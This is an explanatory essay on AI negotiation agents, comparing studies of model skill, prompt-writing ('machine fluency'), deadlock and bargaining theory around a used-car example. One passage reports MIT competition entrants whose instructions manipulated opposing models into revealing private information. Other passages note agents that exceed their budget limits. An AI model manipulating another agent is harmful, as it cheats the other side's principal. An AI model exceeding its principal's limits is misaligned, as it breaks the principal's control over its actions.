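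General test scores are a poor guide to how well an agent negotiates. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in trades over an item worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini have similar scores on general benchmarks, but the smaller model earned much less in these negotiations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a clearly weak buyer. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. A buyer who picks an agent by its general reputation could therefore get one that sells well but buys poorly.

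### When the other side is a person

The most common gap now is between a firm's agent and a person without one. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 negotiate with students at the end of an MBA negotiation course at an elite American business school. In one exercise, the students tried to sell a property to GPT-5. Across 68 completed negotiations, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus.

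The students did about as well as GPT-5 when the deal covered more than the price. In a second exercise, they negotiated a job offer with seven terms, some as the recruiter and others as the candidate. They got 53.8% of the surplus in 40 completed negotiations, but their lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance. They had just been coached on this kind of problem, so untrained people would probably do worse. Haggling over the price of a car looks more like the first exercise, and an ordinary buyer hasn't spent a semester preparing for it. That buyer has a good reason to want an agent, even one somewhat weaker than the dealer's.

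*PieArena* also tested adding software to each model to track what both sides seemed to want and plan the next move. In contests between 13 models, this helped the weaker ones a lot and the best ones only slightly, so the differences narrowed, although GPT-5 stayed ahead. A consumer service with a weaker model could therefore make up part of the gap with good software. However, some models made more arithmetic mistakes when they had to keep track of so much. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in calculations fell from 80% to 57% in the exercises with several terms.

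### Does the gap shrink as models improve?

Agents now rarely make the crudest mistakes. GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B regularly overspent or sold at a loss, while the strongest models in Liang and Xu's self-play experiment never agreed to a losing contract. The leading models also close nearly every deal that would benefit both sides, but differences in price have lasted longer than these failures.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, tested 13 models, up to Claude Opus 4.7, against a program with a secret limit, a secret degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive style. Each model played the same 1,800 negotiations, so differences in the results came from the models and not from which opponents they drew. The leading models almost always reached a deal when one was possible, so they look equally good if judged only by how often they closed a deal. But they got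 different amounts of the surplus, and they differed in how well they guessed the opponent's limit and used the hints in its messages.

A study of more than 30 models suggests that a gap in capability can matter more as models improve. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran over 5,000 games in which agents divided items, bargained over treaties or chose which public projects to fund. They measured general ability by each model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. More capable agents created more total value but also took more from weaker opponents. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of the leading models, so the weaker party was at greater risk from a recent model than from an old one. A 2026 Princeton thesis with the same title, on the same games, counts it as exploitation when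 an agent gets more than it would under a fair benchmark, which for items and treaties is the Nash bargaining solution.

The side with the weaker agent can still benefit if the deal's total value grows enough. Someone who gets 40% of $5,500 has $200 more than someone who gets half of $4,000. But when a car sale is certain and only the price is at stake, every extra dollar that the dealer's more capable agent earns comes from the buyer.

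An agent's bargaining advantage doesn't grow smoothly with its ability. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably get it a better deal, and that capability gaps did less damage in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that a more capable model sometimes did worse than a less capable one when the two sides' interests conflicted strongly.

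All these tests used models that had been surpassed by late 2026, so their exact figures are out of date. General progress would close the gap only if bargaining skill had a ceiling that cheaper models could also reach. The best models benefited only slightly from *PieArena*'s extra software, which might be a sign of such a ceiling, but the differences in surplus among leading models suggest that they hadn't reached it.

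Both sides could also buy the same model, which in Project Deal would have cancelled nearly all of the price difference. Dealers have more reason to pay for a better one, because they can spread the cost over many sales. If Liang and Xu's shares applied to the used car, a dealer who upgraded from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 would earn about $270 more from each buyer who used GPT-5-mini. A dealer who sold a thousand cars a year to such buyers would earn about $270,000 more. The buyer could get back about $110 by upgrading too, or roughly $20 a year for a household that buys a car every five or six years.

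## If everyone has the same model, do differences between people still matter?

Even if the dealer and the household pay for the same model, each still has to tell it what to do, and one of them may be much better at that. In Project Deal, that skill seemed not to matter, since asking an agent to bargain hard had little effect on prices. But in two experiments where people wrote and tested the instructions themselves, the results depended on what they wrote.

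### A used-car market with identical buyers and sellers

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would negotiate over a used 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. The seller could trade it in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. These are the same limits as in the running example.

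Every participant wrote separate instructions for a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. The researchers asked for a "strategic playbook" that would work in many situations, and showed participants good and bad examples. According to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, the bad examples set strict boundaries, such as a maximum price, while the good ones described a strategy and overall goals. Participants could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their final instructions. Their agents then bargained over several rounds with other participants' agents.

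Each participant's bonus was the average surplus their two agents earned, divided by 1,000, with a failed negotiation counted as zero. Someone whose agents got half the surplus in both roles earned $2, and someone whose agents took all of it earned $4.

In an ordinary car market, prices vary partly because people's circumstances differ. One buyer has more money, another needs a car by Monday, and a third would pay extra to avoid an argument. The experiment removed these reasons. Everyone had the same facts, limits and model, and the researchers paid them all for the same thing. A shy participant had no reason to write a timid playbook, because the agent would do the arguing.

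If instructions only passed on the facts and the goal, all the agents should have bargained the same way. Prices would still have varied a little, because language models generate text partly at random, so the same two sets of instructions can lead to different prices on different runs. The researchers took this random variation as their null hypothesis, the result to expect if it made no difference who wrote the instructions.

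For comparison, a separate group of people negotiated over the same car themselves, in real time. Each played either buyer or seller under the same rules as the agents, and their pay also depended on the surplus they got.

### The results varied anyway

The agents' results varied at least as much as people's did. Even splits and surpluses of zero were especially common. A side could end up with zero because the negotiation failed and neither side got any of the $4,000, or because it agreed to a deal at its limit and the other side got all of it.

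People who bargained for themselves most often split the surplus evenly. In Empiricrafting's interview *Alex Imas*, Imas said that norms keep people's results close together because people tend to suggest splitting the difference, but that the agents didn't follow such norms on their own. Some participants had told their agents to propose 50–50 by the end, and those agents did. So at least some of the agents' even splits came from the people who wrote their playbooks.

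Agents may still tend to meet in the middle. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave agents only a short personality and told each side both sides' limits, copies of the same model split the surplus almost equally. The playbooks in the car experiment may have pulled agents away from a middle they would otherwise have reached.

Average prices would hide this kind of variation. If half of all buyers pay $19,000 and the other half pay $21,000, the average buyer share is 50%, the same as if everyone had paid $20,000. A market can therefore look fair on average while many people in it get a poor deal.

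To test whether differences in results came from the people who wrote the agents' instructions, the researchers matched each agent with many opponents. If, for example, one person's buyer consistently pays about $19,500 and another's consistently pays about $20,500 to the same sellers, the gap is probably due to their instructions rather than chance. According to Bronevetsky's account of the talk, 73% of the variation in results depended on who wrote the instructions.

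Luck could still matter a lot in the remaining 27%. If all of it is random and "variation" means variance, as it usually does in such calculations, the outcomes of repeated negotiations between the same two playbooks would have a standard deviation about half that of the whole market. A household with an excellent playbook could still get a bad price on the one car it buys.

### Personality and gender

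Imas and colleagues also collected data on the participants, including demographics, personality, behaviour in economic games and experience of negotiating. Together, these data explained about 17% of the variation, while the wording of the playbooks explained 63%. The researchers measured wording with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The two percentages overlap because a person's traits could affect the deal only through what that person wrote. An embedding also combines a text's subject, tone and strategy, so a car buyer can't tell from the 63% which of these to change.

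The agents had no information about who had written their instructions, yet the writer's gender and personality helped predict the results. The sex that did better when people bargained for themselves did worse through agents. The gap with agents more likely arose because men and women tended to write different instructions than because the other side treated them differently. Different treatment might cause a gap when two people negotiate, but here the opposing agent didn't know the writer's gender.

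Delegating a negotiation to an AI agent could remove one disadvantage and create another. A woman who gets worse offers because of her gender could benefit from an agent that doesn't mention it. But any buyer who writes instructions in a style the model handles badly would face a new disadvantage.

### What is "machine fluency"?

The researchers call the skill behind these differences *machine fluency*, the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it pursues what its principal wants. A good negotiator may lack this skill. A retired car salesman, for example, might be excellent at reading a customer's face but write poor instructions for an agent, because much of what a good salesman does is hard to put into words.

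To explain why wording matters so much, Imas compares language models with ordinary software. An ordinary program given a $10,000 budget for a car would use that number and ignore everything else in the request. A language model responds to all of the text, so details unrelated to the budget can lead it to play a different character. "Please could you try to get me a decent price?" and "Get this car as cheaply as you can" express nearly the same goal, but the first might produce a more apologetic negotiator.

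Instructions are also always incomplete. "Get the best price you can" leaves open whether the agent should lose the car over the last $200. An employer can address such gaps by paying a salesperson commission, which aligns their interests. A car buyer can't motivate a language model this way, and can only word the instructions well and test what the agent does with them. Imas and colleagues call the resulting risk *specification hazard*.

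It is harder to say how much of the variation was due to skill. Participants had at most a few dollars at stake, so some may have submitted their first draft while others tested theirs twenty times. A car buyer with $4,000 at stake would probably try harder, but most car buyers would not have the examples and unlimited free practice that the participants had.

### Would better agents make the problem go away?

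Switching to better models made little difference to the results, according to the researchers' slides. In the interview, Andrey Fradkin, an economist who co-wrote *The Coasean Singularity?*, objected to Imas that better general models are not the same as agents built for bargaining. Fradkin expects personal assistants to hand negotiations over to specialist agents, which would bargain so well that the details of a person's request would matter much less. Imas largely agreed, and said the experiment was meant to prove that the effect exists, not to predict its size in a real economy.

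The objection is a good one, at least for tone and tactics, since a specialist agent could ignore an apologetic request and bargain hard anyway. But it would still need to ask what the buyer can pay, how soon they need the car, and how bad it would be to lose it. People will answer differently, and some will answer carelessly. A buyer who names too high a limit may pay more, since in *The Automated but Risky Game* agents got smaller discounts for buyers with bigger budgets. According to Bronevetsky's notes, training agents specifically to negotiate should reduce the variation, but it could become much larger when people want very different things, a case the experiment deliberately ruled out.

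People may also give an agent preferences that they don't have. Imas described another study, still running at the time of the interview, that measures people's own preferences, including how they weigh the present against the future. It then asks them to set an agent's preferences for the same choices, and they tend to choose the preferences they wish they had. An impatient buyer might therefore ask for a patient agent, which could get a better price, but the buyer would still have to take the bus to work while the agent held out. Impatient sellers did get better prices when Liang and Xu wrote a higher level of patience into the agents' instructions.

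### Warm agents and tough agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of what to put in an agent's instructions, a competition at MIT. The 278 entrants came from more than 40 countries and ranged from students to professional negotiators. They submitted 451 different agents, which held 180,098 negotiations.

Entrants wrote only their agents' instructions. They practised on the sale of a used lamp, then submitted their agents to a preliminary round, where the exercise was the sale of a used table and entrants hadn't seen it in advance. After getting feedback, they had five days to revise their instructions, with another practice exercise about a rental contract. In the final round, the agents negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. In the last two, the agents could create extra value by giving way on terms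 that mattered more to the other side.

The competition was a round robin in which each agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each kind of exercise, so an agent couldn't do well just by drawing weak opponents. The results also depend on who entered. Instructions that work well against several hundred enthusiasts' agents might work less well against a car dealer's agent.

The researchers had GPT-4.5 score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, and one of them checked a sample by hand. Warm instructions told the agent to be friendly and to show understanding of the other side's needs. Dominant ones told it to be firm and to push for its own interests. An agent could be both, so the researchers estimated the two effects together:

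result = a + b × warmth + c × dominance + error

Here b is the difference in outcome between equally dominant agents that are one point apart in warmth, and c is the difference between equally warm agents that are one point apart in dominance. The formula doesn't prove that warmth caused the difference, because people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

Across all negotiations, including those that failed, warmer agents did better on every measure, getting more for themselves, creating more value, and leaving the other side more satisfied. Other AI agents supplied the satisfaction ratings, which correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.58). More dominant agents also got more for themselves in the exercises that were only about price.

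The results change if we count only the negotiations that ended in a deal. In the rental and job exercises, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more than submissive ones. Dominant agents also got better prices for the chair. So warm agents did well overall by reaching more deals, not by getting better terms.

In the used car example, suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 95% of its negotiations and gets 45% of the $4,000 surplus each time. It earns an average of $1,710 per negotiation. A tough agent that gets 55% of the surplus but reaches a deal only 75% of the time earns $1,650. Customers who saw only the completed deals would still think the tough agent was the better negotiator.

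Comparing only completed deals may also be slightly unfair to warm agents. If a warm agent reaches deals with stubborn opponents, its average includes some mediocre prices. When a cold agent fails to reach a deal with the same opponent, there is no price to include in its average.

Transcripts of the negotiations fit this explanation. Warm agents asked more questions, thanked the other side more and used more positive language, all of which were associated with reaching a deal. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations were more likely to end without a deal.

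This advice may become less useful over time. Warmth helps by preventing failed negotiations, so it helps less when agents hardly ever fail. In Liang and Xu's self-play experiment, nearly every negotiation ended in a deal. If real markets become like that, results will depend on the terms of completed deals, which dominance improved but warmth didn't.

Preparation helped without this trade-off. The agent that earned the most points in the rental and job exercises had instructions to think privately, before making an offer, about its goals, its limits, the value of each term and the other side's likely priorities. It also ranked in the top 1% for creating value, and its opponents gave it the second-highest satisfaction rating. Negotiation textbooks have recommended these preparation steps to people for decades, and a buyer could copy them.

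Some other entrants wrote instructions that manipulated the opposing model or got it to reveal private information. One such agent was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for opponents' satisfaction. That hurt it in this competition because the ranking included satisfaction, but it would hurt a dealer much less in a one-off car sale. Giving both sides the same model doesn't protect against such tricks, because whoever knows the model's weaknesses has the advantage.

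### Why Project Deal found so little

These results seem to conflict with Project Deal, but the three experiments gave people very different chances to influence their agents:

| | Imas and colleagues | Vaccaro and colleagues | Anthropic's Project Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | A cash bonus for surplus | Prizes and public recognition | The goods and money traded |
| Instructions | A written playbook for each role | Detailed written instructions | Prompts based on a short interview |
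| Chance to test | Unlimited simulations | Practice cases and a preliminary round | None |
| Model | The same for everyone | Entrants supplied only instructions | Claude Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 |
| What the researchers compared | Writers and whole texts | Warmth and dominance scores | Whether people asked for aggression |

The most important difference between the experiments is probably who turned a person's wishes into instructions. In Project Deal, the prompts came from interviews with Claude, which may have removed many of the differences in wording that mattered in the car experiment. Project Deal's participants also couldn't see whether an instruction worked. An MIT entrant whose agent lost deals by starting too low could change the instructions before the final, but the Anthropic employee who asked for lowball offers had no such chance.

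Incentives probably mattered too. The car experiment rewarded only surplus. The employees kept what their agents bought, so they had some reason to want good prices, but they were trading with colleagues and some wanted to be nice.

Anthropic also tested a narrower question. It considered only whether someone asked for aggression, but other parts of the same instructions may have affected the price. In the car experiment, measured traits explained 17% of the variation, and the researchers would have concluded that people mattered much less if they hadn't also looked at the full wording. Project Deal was also small enough to miss a modest effect.

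The models are a less likely explanation, because better ones made little difference in the car experiment. But that experiment is no longer recent. The Marginal Revolution post *Agentic interactions* (2025) included its abstract in the same month that Project Deal took place, and the paper by Vaccaro and colleagues is also from 2025, so neither experiment can show how much today's models depend on their instructions. To test this directly, researchers could have Claude interview the people in the car experiment, then check whether their results became more alike.

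### What a shared model can equalise

Two people with the same model have the same help with arithmetic, market research and polite emails. If Project Deal is a guide, an interview could also make up for some of the difference in their writing skill. A provider that interviews its customers and writes their instructions would be most helpful to those with the least machine fluency, but its choices would affect every customer at once. If its standard instructions favoured closing quickly, thousands of households might overpay by the same few hundred dollars, and none would have a neighbour's better result to compare with their own.

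Customers could also stay more involved. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) points out that both experiments with written instructions don't examine how much control a person keeps during the negotiation. Their participants wrote the instructions and then let the agent act alone. A buyer who approves each offer could stop an agent that was about to lose the car over $200. But approving offers would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and a nervous buyer might approve a bad offer just to be finished.

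When both sides use the same model, a dealer still has more chances than a household to learn how to use it well. The dealer can try one strategy on 500 customers and another on the next 500, then keep whichever earns more. A household buys too few cars to learn much from its own results, so it would need a provider that runs similar tests across thousands of buyers and keeps the strategy that saves them the most money. Even then, a buyer who needs a car by Monday has to choose between telling the agent so, which may lead it to accept a higher price, and keeping quiet, which may leave them without a car.

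## Why do agents sometimes fail to agree?

A *deadlock* is a negotiation that ends without a deal even though one would have benefited both sides. Some deadlocks come from bad bargaining, as when an agent keeps repeating an offer that the other side has already refused. But even perfect negotiators would sometimes deadlock, because neither side knows how far the other can go, and so each asks for a little too much. A negotiator who can't give way also often gets a better price, so both sides have a reason to make themselves unable to give way, and if both do, they can fail to agree.

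### What hidden limits cost

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed the simplest version of the problem in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The buyer and the seller each submit one sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint between the two prices. Otherwise there is no sale, and neither can submit another price.

Suppose the dealer's and buyer's limits for the used car are each equally likely to be anywhere from $15,000 to $25,000, and each side knows only its own. If both wrote down their true limits, they would trade whenever a deal could benefit them. But a buyer who would pay $22,000 gains by writing down slightly less. The lower bid lowers the price in every deal that still goes through, and it loses only deals at nearly $22,000, which were worth almost nothing to the buyer. The dealer has the same reason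 to ask for more than its true limit.

We can put the limits on a scale from 0 ($15,000) to 1 ($25,000), with v as the buyer's limit and c as the dealer's. To find how much each side should exaggerate, we look for an equilibrium in which each side's price rises linearly with its limit.

1. Suppose dealers' asking prices are spread evenly upwards from a lowest price L. A buyer who bids b trades only with dealers who ask less than b, and pays (L + 3b)/4 on average. The buyer's expected gain is proportional to (b − L) × (v − (L + 3b)/4), which is largest when b = 2v/3 + L/3.
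2. By the same reasoning, if H is the highest bid that any buyer makes, a dealer does best by asking 2c/3 + H/3.
3. The lowest asking price comes from a dealer with a limit of 0, so L = H/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with a limit of 1, so H = 2/3 + L/3. Together these give L = 1/4 and H = 3/4.

The buyer therefore bids 2v/3 + 1/12, the dealer asks 2c/3 + 1/4, and they trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4, or $2,500. With the usual limits of $22,000 and $18,000, the buyer bids $20,500, the dealer asks $19,500, and the car sells for $20,000. If the buyer's limit were $20,000, the bid would be about $19,167, below the dealer's $19,500, and the sale would fail even though it could have created $2,000 of value.

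In this equilibrium, 44% of the pairs who could have benefited from a deal don't make one. These pairs have the least to gain, so the share of value lost is smaller than 44%. The expected gain is 9/64, compared with 1/6 if every worthwhile sale took place, so the pairs get 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gain.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Better rules can't recover the missing 16%. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered one buyer and one seller of a single item, under these conditions:

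- Each side knows its own limit but not the other's, and one limit gives no clue to the other.
- Each limit can fall anywhere within some range, and the two ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain.
- Each side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- No outsider puts money in.

They proved that under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that rational parties will trade if and only if the buyer's limit is higher than the seller's.

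The theorem covers every set of rules, including many rounds of haggling. The proof uses an imaginary trusted broker, who asks both sides for their limits in confidence and then bargains exactly as they would have. If one side could gain by lying to the broker, it could also have gained by bargaining differently in the original negotiation. So any procedure that rational parties could follow has an equivalent in which they tell a broker the truth, and the proof only has to cover those equivalents. A loyal AI agent does for one side what this broker does for both, so using agents doesn't avoid the problem, however fast or clever they are.

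An outside subsidy can remove the incentive to lie about limits. Suppose the buyer paid the dealer's limit of $18,000 and the dealer received the buyer's limit of $22,000. Neither could improve their own price by lying, but an outsider would have to supply the other $4,000, which is the whole surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, when both limits are spread evenly over the same range, no smaller subsidy would be enough on average. They also show that, in this case, no unsubsidised procedure can do better than the sealed-offer equilibrium. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, found that the sealed-offer game has many equilibria and that, in other cases, they usually waste more of the surplus than the theorem shows is unavoidable.

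The theorem holds only under certain conditions. If the seller's limit is always either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. Garratt and Pycia argue in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade is also possible if the parties are risk-averse enough, and that realistic levels of risk aversion may be sufficient. The theorem also assumes that both sides exploit their private information. Two agents that always told the truth would make every worthwhile deal, but each principal would then have a reason to switch to an agent that exaggerated.

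### Winning by being unable to give way

Two sides can deadlock even when both know that a deal would benefit them. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to them. The seller has no reason to believe that $16,000 is the buyer's final offer. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

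Skill at arguing doesn't help the seller here, and may not help the buyer either. Schelling notes that a clever negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is.

This is dangerous when both sides do it at once. In another of his examples, the parties bargain by letter, and an offer becomes binding as soon as its writer signs it. If the buyer signs at $16,000 while the seller signs at $19,000, neither can accept the other's letter when it arrives.

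The economist Vincent Crawford asked in 1982 whether rational parties would take this risk. In his model, both sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands conflict, each side learns how much it would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would lose, and then decides whether to back down. If neither does, there is no deal.

A simplified version with the used car shows why they might take the risk. Each agent can stay flexible or try to commit to getting $3,000 of the $4,000 surplus. An attempt works 40% of the time. If only one side is committed, the other accepts the remaining $1,000. If neither is, they split the surplus equally, and if both are, they get nothing. The average gains, with the buyer's first, are:

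| | Dealer tries to commit | Dealer stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer tries to commit** | $1,680, $1,680 | $2,400, $1,600 |
| **Buyer stays flexible** | $1,600, $2,400 | $2,000, $2,000 |

The buyer and the dealer each do better by trying to commit, whatever the other does. So both try, 16% of the sales fail, and each side ends up $320 worse off on average than if both had stayed flexible.

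If attempts to commit worked 80% of the time, a buyer who expected the dealer to commit would gain an average of $1,200 by staying flexible, compared with $720 by trying to commit too. The outcome would then depend on which side expected the other to give in. If both sides expected this, they could deadlock.

### Do fixed instructions count as a commitment?

Schelling saw that people could use a bargaining agent to commit themselves to a position. His example is a buyer's representative whose board has authorised up to $16,000 and can't meet again for months. The commitment works only if the board can't change the instructions and the seller knows it.

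A car buyer can tell an AI agent never to pay more than $18,500, but the dealer's agent sees only a message claiming that limit. The message could be a bluff, like the bread seller's false minimum price in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment. To make the limit believable, a platform might have to show the buyer's instruction to both sides and lock it until the talks end.

Unless the buyer's instruction is locked, the buyer can change it at any time, so a patient dealer may wait for a better offer. A buyer who can't change it, for example because they are on a long flight, is in a stronger position if the dealer knows this. The model may also fail to follow the instruction, as some weaker models did when they went over budget in *The Automated but Risky Game*, so under pressure it might exceed even a visible and unchangeable limit.

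Dealers probably find it easier to commit to a position than households do. Schelling observes that a party with many other negotiations can stake its reputation on this one by saying that any concession here would force it to concede the same to everyone else. A household that buys one car every five years can't say that, but a company whose agents bargain for thousands of households could, if it published its policy and kept to it. If dealers' agents had an equally firm policy, though, households and dealers could repeatedly reach deadlock.

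People who can commit to a minimum share tend to demand less than theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people play the ultimatum game with 12 euros. If the responder rejected the split, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In some versions, the responder or both players could first announce a binding minimum share that both could see. In theory, a selfish responder who can commit should demand 10 euros. Responders demanded about half of the 12 euros, and when both players could commit, both tended to demand half. In the later rounds, these pairs reached a deal almost every time, while pairs who couldn't commit still lost some deals.

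This result may not carry over to AI agents. The players could be certain that every commitment was real, and most seem to have considered an even split fair. In the used-car experiment by Imas and colleagues, agents didn't follow that norm unless someone told them to.

### How often do AI agents deadlock?

Zhu and colleagues call a negotiation a "deadlock" if it reaches the 30-round limit without a deal or a clear refusal. They found that deadlocks were especially common when weak models, above all Qwen2.5-7B, acted as buyers with low budgets. In the transcripts, buyers' agents often kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price.

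But in many of these cases, no price could have suited both sides, so they were not deadlocks in the sense used here. The lowest budget was 80% of the seller's cost, which gave the buyer about $17,277 for a Toyota Camry that cost the seller $21,596. The agent should have walked away. By continuing to bargain, it wasted computing time but didn't lose a worthwhile deal.

Deal rates are better evidence of missed sales. GPT-4o-mini earned the highest profit margin of any seller, but it closed too few deals to earn a high total profit. OpenAI's o3 also closed fewer deals than average as a seller, at every budget level. Yet in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 closed the largest share of worthwhile deals of any seller. Bergemann and colleagues included expert advice on when to make concessions in their instructions, while Zhu and colleagues deliberately kept theirs simple. How often a model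 fails to reach a deal may therefore depend as much on its instructions as on the model.

Later experiments report agreement in nearly every negotiation, but most of them hardly test the theorem, because a worthwhile deal always existed. In Liang and Xu's supply contract, the agents always had something to divide, and the main loss from haggling was delay. Miceli-Barone and colleagues hid the agents' limits, but the seller's and buyer's ranges didn't overlap. A seller of rice would always accept $2.10 and a buyer would always pay it, so two agents that knew the ranges could have traded at that price every time.

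In a harder test by Bergemann and colleagues, each pair of models negotiated over 400 items for which a worthwhile deal existed and 200 for which none did, without knowing which were which. The models missed about 6% of the worthwhile deals, ranging from 2% when o3 was the buyer to 13.6% when Gemini 2.5 Flash was. When no worthwhile deal existed, they correctly failed to agree at least 98% of the time.

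Even this test was fairly easy. For an item listed on Craigslist at $1,000, the seller's lowest acceptable price was between $300 and $450, and the buyer's highest was between $200 and $1,050. Every seller would have accepted a fixed price of $450, which would have captured about 98% of the possible gains. The agents didn't know these ranges, but they could look up the item's past high and low prices. A deal rate this high would be much more surprising if both limits came from the same range, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game.

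It is hard to say whether people fail to agree more or less often than agents do. The largest record of human haggling is the eBay Best Offer data that Backus and colleagues studied. Sellers there gradually lowered their offers and buyers raised theirs, according to Bergemann and colleagues, and people bargained differently over cheap items than over expensive ones, because haggling takes effort whatever the item costs. But the offers don't reveal the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. When a buyer gives up on a $300 guitar, we can't tell from the record whether any price would have suited both sides. The share of eBay negotiations that fail therefore can't be compared directly with the agents' 6%.

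Green and Plunkett used the eBay data to train agents, which did better than human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. These tactics may work less well if both sides use them, since longer conversations in the MIT competition more often ended without a deal.

### Agents that agree too easily

An agent can avoid deadlock by accepting almost any offer, but its principal then gets a worse deal. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 as a seller closed more deals than average at every buyer budget level, but it earned the lowest total profit of the nine models. GPT-4.1 earned about 13 times as much. When the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss in almost 18.5% of cases. Even o4-mini sometimes sold at a loss to these buyers, though it never did to buyers with bigger budgets.

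Buyers' agents with large budgets had a milder form of the same fault. They tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell within the budget, without seeking a lower one, which helps explain their smaller discounts.

In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, agents sometimes made a deal when no price could benefit both sides, and the seller nearly always took the loss. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 2.3% of these cases, averaged over all buyers, while no model overpaid as a buyer in more than 0.4%. These deals happened even though the instructions told every agent to check each price against its limit before deciding. Training can make the problem worse. Against o3-mini, an opponent it never met in training, the Qwen3-8B seller accepted losing deals in 4% of such cases before any training and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The researchers propose adding to the training score an explicit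 penalty for deals beyond the agent's limit.

Ordinary software could also stop the agent from accepting any price beyond the limit. This would prevent outright losses, though the agent could still settle too early at a price just inside the limit. If a platform certified the block to the other side, the block would become a commitment of the kind Schelling described. A buyer willing to pay $22,000 could then block any price above $18,500, and a dealer who had blocked any price below $21,000 would lose the sale.

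## Does a market with many agents give fairer prices than a two-party deal?

A buyer with offers from several dealers doesn't have to out-negotiate any of them. Agents can collect offers with little effort, so they might bring competition to purchases that now involve haggling with a single seller. In simulated markets, this works well when an agent sees a few good options and compares them. But many agents accept the first offer they receive and so lose most of the benefit of having several.

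### What competition does to the price

Suppose four dealers are selling identical used cars, and the lowest prices they would accept are $18,000, $18,600, $19,200 and $20,000. The buyer would pay up to $22,000. If the buyer's agent plays the dealers against one another, the price falls to about $18,600, because the first dealer only has to match the second dealer's lowest price. The buyer then gets 85% of the $4,000 surplus, even if all four dealers have better agents than the buyer does.

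A price of about $18,600 is far from an equal split, but it may be fairer in another way, because it no longer depends on how badly the buyer wants the car. A buyer with a limit of $19,000 would pay the same. But competition hurts buyers when several of them want the only car available.

How offers meet matters as well as the number of traders. Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* recounts two classic experiments. In 1948 Edward Chamberlin let buyers and sellers meet at random and haggle in pairs. Prices fluctuated, and the traders realised only part of the possible surplus. In 1962 Vernon Smith had traders announce their offers publicly, and prices quickly settled near the competitive level, where supply equals demand. In Smith's format, called a *continuous double auction*, buyers and sellers can both make offers at any time, and a trade happens whenever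 a bid meets an asking price.

### Traders that bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993) used trading programs with no skill to test how much of this success came from the traders' skill. *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022) traces the idea to a university course on program trading, where students had written trading programs and wanted to compete against one by their teacher. Gode and Sunder wrote them a one-line strategy in which a seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and the item's value to it.

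Six such buyers and six such sellers realised about 99% of the possible surplus, as much as human traders did. Gode and Sunder assumed their software was faulty and spent months looking for errors, but none of the bugs they found changed the result. When they let the programs make offers that would lose money, the share of surplus realised fell to roughly 90% (Ladley, 2012, *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*).

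Sunder explains the high efficiency by looking at how a market can waste value. Traders might make deals at a loss, but these programs never did. A buyer and a seller might also fail to agree on a worthwhile deal. If each names one random price between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum, they fail to agree half the time, but a double auction gives them many more attempts.

Finally, the item might go to someone who values it less than another buyer does. The rule that the highest bid wins limits this loss. Suppose the dealer would take $18,000, one buyer would pay up to $22,000, and hundreds of others would pay up to $20,000. Each buyer submits one random bid between $18,000 and their own limit. One of the others will bid almost exactly $20,000, so the first buyer wins only by bidding more than that, which happens half the time. Otherwise, the car goes to someone who values it $2,000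 less. The average loss is $1,000, or 25% of the possible $4,000 gain.

No other limit for the crowd would make the loss larger. With a limit of $21,000, those buyers would win three times out of four and waste only $1,000 each time, for an average loss of $750. With a limit of $19,000, they would waste $3,000 each time they won, but they would win only a quarter of the time, so the average loss would again be $750. In Sunder's models, letting sellers name prices too cuts the worst-case loss from 25% to about 19%.

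### Efficient markets with uneven prices

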